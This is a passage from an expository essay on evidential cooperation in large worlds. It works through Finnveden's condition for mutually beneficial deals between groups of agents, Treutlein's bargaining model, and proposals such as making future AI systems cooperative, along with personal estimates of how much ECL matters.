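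Agents may also be less useful to us the more they resemble us. Nguyen and Aldred think misaligned superintelligences (ones with goals their makers didn't intend) might have the most power to help us but correlate least with our decisions. Our near copies in other branches of the quantum multiverse correlate with us strongly but can offer little, since they mostly want what we want and are already pursuing it.

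### When two groups can make a deal

In the million-agent model everyone has the same two options, but Finnveden derives a more general condition for agents with different opportunities. Suppose Alice can accept a loss of l_A by her own values to produce a gain of g_B by Bob's, and Bob can accept a loss of l_B by his values to produce a gain of g_A by Alice's. Let c_AB be how much Alice thinks her taking part raises the probability that Bob takes part, and let c_BA be Bob's corresponding estimate. Alice gains if c_AB × g_A is greater than l_A, and Bob gains if c_BA × g_B is greater than l_B.

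Suppose Bob can scale his contribution up or down by any factor *k*, which changes his loss and Alice's gain in proportion. The two requirements become

k × c_AB × g_A / l_A > 1 and c_BA × g_B / (k × l_B) > 1.

If both left-hand sides exceed 1, so does their product, and *k* cancels out of the product. Conversely, if the product exceeds 1, Bob can choose the *k* that makes the two sides equal, and each is then greater than 1. So a deal that benefits both exists exactly when

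c_AB × c_BA × (g_A × g_B) / (l_A × l_B) > 1.

In Finnveden's example, Alice wants as many paperclips as possible and Bob wants staples. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, so she can provide six staples for each paperclip she gives up. Bob can make either for $6, so he can provide one paperclip for each staple he gives up. If the correlation is 0.1 in each direction, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, which is too low for a deal.

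Now let there be enormous numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob. If Alice takes part, the main cost to her values is no longer the paperclips she fails to make herself. It is the paperclips that other agents like her fail to make, because her decision is evidence about theirs too. Let n_A and n_B be the sizes of the two groups, and let c_AA and c_BB be the correlations within each group. The requirements are now

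n_B × c_AB × g_A > n_A × c_AA × l_A

for Alice, and

n_A × c_BA × g_B > n_B × c_BB × l_B

for Bob. Rearranging and multiplying them as before removes the group sizes, which leaves

(c_AB × c_BA) / (c_AA × c_BB) × (g_A × g_B) / (l_A × l_B) > 1.

Finnveden sets the correlations within each group at 0.2. The left-hand side is then (0.01 / 0.04) × 6 = 1.5, so a deal exists, although none did for a single pair with the same correlations. Group size affects the terms of the deal but not whether one exists. If the groups are equally large, both gain when Bob's side gives up between two and three staples for every paperclip Alice's side gives up. If Bob's group is ten times as large, the range falls to between 0.2 and 0.3 staples per agent.

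If the correlations between the groups in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the left-hand side would drop to 0.375 and no deal would be possible. Halving the correlations divides the left-hand side by four because it depends on both groups' estimates. If the correlation between the groups is 0.1 for the commitment but 0.05 for the particular act, then with the example's gains, the groups can benefit from the commitment but not from deciding act by act. Agents that decide act by act can still cooperate when the gains are large enough relative to the losses. At a correlation of 0.05, the product of the two groups' gains must be more than 16 times the product of their losses, which it would be if each group could provide more than four units for every unit it gave up.

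The condition doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utilities, since each gain is divided by a loss to the same values. It requires everyone to know how large the groups are. Suppose each agent treats its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common, so that each group thinks it is twice as large as the other. Each group then expects twice the loss for the same gain. In the original example, the figure falls from 1.5 to 0.375, the same as if the cross-correlations had been halved. Everyone in a group must also be in the same position, although Finnveden is optimistic that some variation would leave room for deals.

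Finnveden is fairly convinced that the part of the formula containing the correlations should be below 1 in any reasonable situation, though he hasn't proved it. This should hold even when some agents believe they have more influence on another group than on their own, as a follower of EDT might if they think that few humans but many AI systems accept EDT. Those AI systems would also think they have little influence on humans, which should keep that part of the formula below 1. If he is right, cooperation always starts at a disadvantage that differences in what agents can do must make up for.

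### Choosing one deal from many

Finnveden's condition determines whether a beneficial deal exists, but many such deals usually exist, and agents who can't communicate have to settle on the same one. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem. The agents don't actually bargain, but Treutlein suggests that a well-supported solution to a bargaining problem could be a natural choice for similar agents to make independently.

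In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility rises by one for each unit that either of them spends on her values. Bob's values have diminishing returns, so spending *x* units on them in one place produces √(2x) of utility. If each spends only on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. They can both do better, because the first units Alice spends on Bob's values achieve far more than the last units Bob spends on them himself.

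An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Here that requires Alice and Bob to spend the same amount on Bob's values, since otherwise they could shift some of the spending to where it does more. Treutlein shows that, in general, agents must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach such an outcome. In this case, any equal amount between 1.25 and 2.5 units leaves both better off than if they hadn't cooperated. Alice prefers 1.25 and Bob prefers 2.5.

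Treutlein objects to setting the weights by a fixed scaling rule, such as giving all the utility functions the same variance, because this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. He prefers to choose the outcome directly, and he thinks the Nash bargaining solution may be the one that stands out. It maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have had without a compromise. In the example, each agent devotes about 1.85 units to Bob's values, which gives Alice 11.31 and Bob 3.84.

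EDT alone can't determine this choice. Treutlein uses Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about everyone's actions in which each action that an agent might take is the best one given what it indicates about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium, but Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on the one where everyone looks after only their own values is one too. So every deal from 1.25 to 2.5 is consistent with EDT if the agents have suitable beliefs about one another. They need some other reason to expect the same deal, and a simple rule supported by plausible axioms might provide one.

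The Nash solution depends on what would happen without a deal, which isn't obvious for agents who never negotiate. They might each pursue their own values, or they might choose the fallback that would put them in the strongest bargaining position, as someone making threats would. Treutlein thinks coercion shouldn't matter for ECL, since nobody makes an explicit threat, but he leaves the question open. Some agents may also do better by excluding the rest, as in Finnveden's game with three buttons. Treutlein shows that if each agent's contribution to total value is independent of the others', there is always a compromise that no group would gain by leaving. He has to assume, though, that a group that leaves would expect the remaining agents to choose whichever of their Pareto-optimal responses is worst for the group. If the remaining agents go back to pursuing their own values instead, there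 may be no stable compromise that leaves everyone better off.

Treutlein's model fits the commitment reading. He treats ECL as a single decision, such as committing to a policy, and assumes that agents can commit and won't revise the compromise after learning more about their own position. He considers this plausible if agents can bind themselves or if they never learn enough to change their assessment. An agent that decides act by act meets neither condition, because it learns something about its position from each new opportunity and can withdraw each time.

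Treutlein's treatment of uncertainty still helps in comparing the two readings. In his model, an agent weights what it expects from others by the probability that they have other values, and weights what its own side gives up by the probability that they share its values. He argues that these probabilities can include doubts about how similar agents are. In his example, two value systems have equal resources, and utility rises with the square root of what agents spend. As the weight on the other side falls, the gains from cooperating fall roughly with the square of that weight. This is because a lower weight reduces both how much each side gives and how much it values what it receives, which he calls a "double decrease".

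This effect is easy to calculate in the symmetrical case. Let *r* be the weight on agents with the other values divided by the weight on agents with one's own. If everyone spends a share *x* of their resources on the other values, each side's expected utility is proportional to √(1 − x) + r√x. This expression is highest when x = r²/(1 + r²), where it equals √(1 + r²), compared with 1 if nobody cooperates.

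| Relative weight *r* | Share spent on the other values | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% |

In the million-agent model, helping became a mistake when the ratio dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, because agents could give only everything or nothing. If they can give any amount and the first units do the most good, they should still help at 0.1, but only a little. On these assumptions, the commitment reading supports spending a fifth of one's resources on the values of others, and the act reading supports a few favours that use few resources. The gains would fall more slowly if returns diminished faster, as Treutlein finds when utility rises with the logarithm of what agents spend.

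### What to do at present

A person who accepts the commitment reading and expects to follow through has reason to make a general resolve now and work out later what it requires. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* advises people to leave the exact set of partners to the future and, for now, to prefer actions that are likely to be good for many sorts of values without much harm to their own. One of its examples is taking a more pluralistic view of morality.

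On the act reading, each favour has to be justified on its own. The case for a favour is strongest when people with different values can be shown to reason alike, and Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* describes one such case. Among people who care greatly about the far future, some focus on bringing about good things and others on preventing suffering, but members of both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways. Finnveden suggests that they should help each other when the benefit is large relative to what they sacrifice, give somewhat more weight to their skills and less to their values when choosing work, and avoid serving their own side in ways that do considerable harm to the other.

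He guesses that his decisions give at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. If so, he should care at least 10 percent as much about their values as about his own. At 10 percent, a favour is worthwhile if it does ten times as much good by their values as harm by his. At 50 percent, which would be easier to defend for a general commitment, twice as much good is enough. Someone unsure which reading is right can therefore start with the favours that pass the stricter test.

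Someone persuaded by DiGiovanni or Buhler that the ratio is close to zero has no reason to do either, but can still be generous for ordinary reasons, such as expecting thanks or caring about the people involved.

Some proposals also depend on how common particular values are. One is that ECL gives us a reason to spend less effort on struggles over whose values will prevail. In Finnveden's example, a supporter of faction A can either fight faction B or work on something both factions want. If the supporter works on the shared goal, that is evidence that B's supporters on distant planets where A is the rival will do the same, which gives A more influence there. Finnveden thinks the argument is sound but currently of little use, because the rivalries that matter most, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, aren't mainly about values of this kind.

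He also suggests giving more weight to preventing suffering. Many agents may agree on what suffering is while disagreeing about what would make a wonderful future. If ten times as many agents share one's idea of suffering as share one's idea of a wonderful future, but the average correlation with them is half as strong, the value of working against suffering relative to working towards that future rises fivefold. Group sizes cancel in Finnveden's condition, but they matter here because the agent is choosing which of its own concerns to emphasise rather than negotiating terms with another group.

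### Making future AI systems cooperative

The proponents' main practical proposal is to make future AI systems cooperative towards other values. Future decision-makers will probably know much more than we do about what distant agents want, and may control far greater resources. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* recommends that any advanced AI systems people build be cooperative, whether or not they end up with the goals their makers intended. Such systems would probably benefit many kinds of agents, so we don't need to identify any of them in advance.

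*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* argues that the proposal doesn't postpone ECL, because trying to make AI systems cooperate is itself the action that civilisations share. Not all the civilisations that genuinely try will succeed, but to a first approximation they will all benefit from the ones that do. A civilisation can therefore do its part even if its own attempt fails, just as a player whose finger slips has still decided to pay.

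The attempt has to be genuine, since a token attempt is evidence of token attempts elsewhere. Suppose that a civilisation making a serious attempt loses 10 units by its own values and has a 30 percent chance of producing AI systems that provide 100 units for another civilisation. A token attempt loses it 1 unit and has a 1 percent chance. There is one other civilisation, and making either sort of attempt raises the probability that it makes the same sort by 50 percentage points. The serious attempt is then worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 units, and the token attempt is worth 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5 units. In reality there are many levels of effort, as *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* acknowledges, so a moderate effort is presumably evidence mainly of moderate efforts.

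This proposal falls between the two readings. People can fund research on cooperative AI now, so the proposal doesn't rely on their keeping a resolution for decades. If they succeed, an AI system does the cooperating, and its makers' later temptations matter less. But what they do has to fit the description "try to make one's successors cooperative". A particular project at one laboratory may have no close parallel elsewhere, and people might take it up for reasons unrelated to distant agents. The AI system must also keep cooperating when it acts. A system that follows ordinary EDT might conclude from its own position that it has no reason to help anyone.

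It isn't clear how to do this. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* thinks nobody is likely to solve decision theory in time to give AI systems the right one, and would rather make the systems competent at philosophy and let them work it out before they make decisions this important. Nguyen largely agrees, and suggests starting with tests of how AI systems reason about decision theory and how training affects their views. Nguyen also suggests steering systems away from early actions that would weaken their correlation with other agents, though the loss from such actions may be negligible.

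Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* mentions trying to ensure that misaligned AI systems are at least willing to compromise and not spiteful. This could benefit other civilisations even if the systems never think about ECL. Helping distant misaligned AI systems get what they want is much more speculative, because human decisions may be poor evidence about theirs, and Finnveden finds it hard to tell which changes would be improvements.

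*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* warns that the proposal may compete with work on giving AI systems the intended goals. The case for acting now is strongest if how people build AI systems affects what those systems eventually conclude about decision theory. If all capable reasoners will reach the same view anyway, there is much less to gain.

### Personal estimates

Two estimates of how much ECL matters look alike but measure different things. Finnveden's is that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as important to benefit distant civilisations broadly, compared with benefiting one's own values. He starts from how much we would care about those civilisations without ECL. Let *f* be the average overlap between our values and theirs, where 1 means that we care as much about a benefit to their values as about one to ours. Let *b/a* be the average correlation with civilisations weighted by how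 much their values differ from ours, divided by the average weighted by how much their values overlap with ours. ECL then multiplies the importance of benefiting a random civilisation by

1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f.

Finnveden puts *f* at about 18 percent. He sees a one-third chance that he will end up with simple values, such as caring about pleasure, that a third of evolved civilisations share. Otherwise he expects to care about benefits to them 10 percent as much as about benefits to his own values. He says he is pretty clueless about *b/a* and guesses a third. These estimates give a factor of about 2.5, and his range allows for further thought. He calls the inputs terrible and advises against taking them too seriously.

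Changing *b/a* shows how the two readings would affect this estimate. With the same *f*, a ratio of 0.5 gives a factor of about 3.3, and a ratio of 0.1 gives about 1.5, the bottom of Finnveden's range. The factor also depends heavily on how much one already cared about such benefits. If *f* were 2 percent and *b/a* were a third, ECL would make them about 17 times as important, but only because they had counted for so little before. The factor doesn't measure the total value of working on cooperative AI or its value relative to other work on AI.

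*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reports that Oesterheld, in conversation, estimated that acting on ECL is worth as much to his values as having 1.5 to 5 times the resources. He would be indifferent between a universe in which everyone in a position similar to his acts on ECL and one in which nobody does, but he and the others in such positions who share his values have 1.5 to 5 times the resources.

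The two measures can differ widely, as in the million-agent model. Spreading the money yields $30.33 instead of $21, which by Oesterheld's measure is like having about 1.4 times the resources. By Finnveden's measure, the factor is about 50, because an agent that shares its values with only 1 percent of the population would otherwise care very little about helping a random member.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that learning everything one would need to know about ECL would be 5 to 10 percent as valuable as learning the same about alignment. He later said that some of the numbers behind this guess seemed too low.

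Oesterheld's comparison assumes that agents who decide to act on ECL follow through. If agents in the million-agent model did so only 20 percent of the time, and otherwise took the dollar for themselves, the 1.4 would fall to about 1.1.
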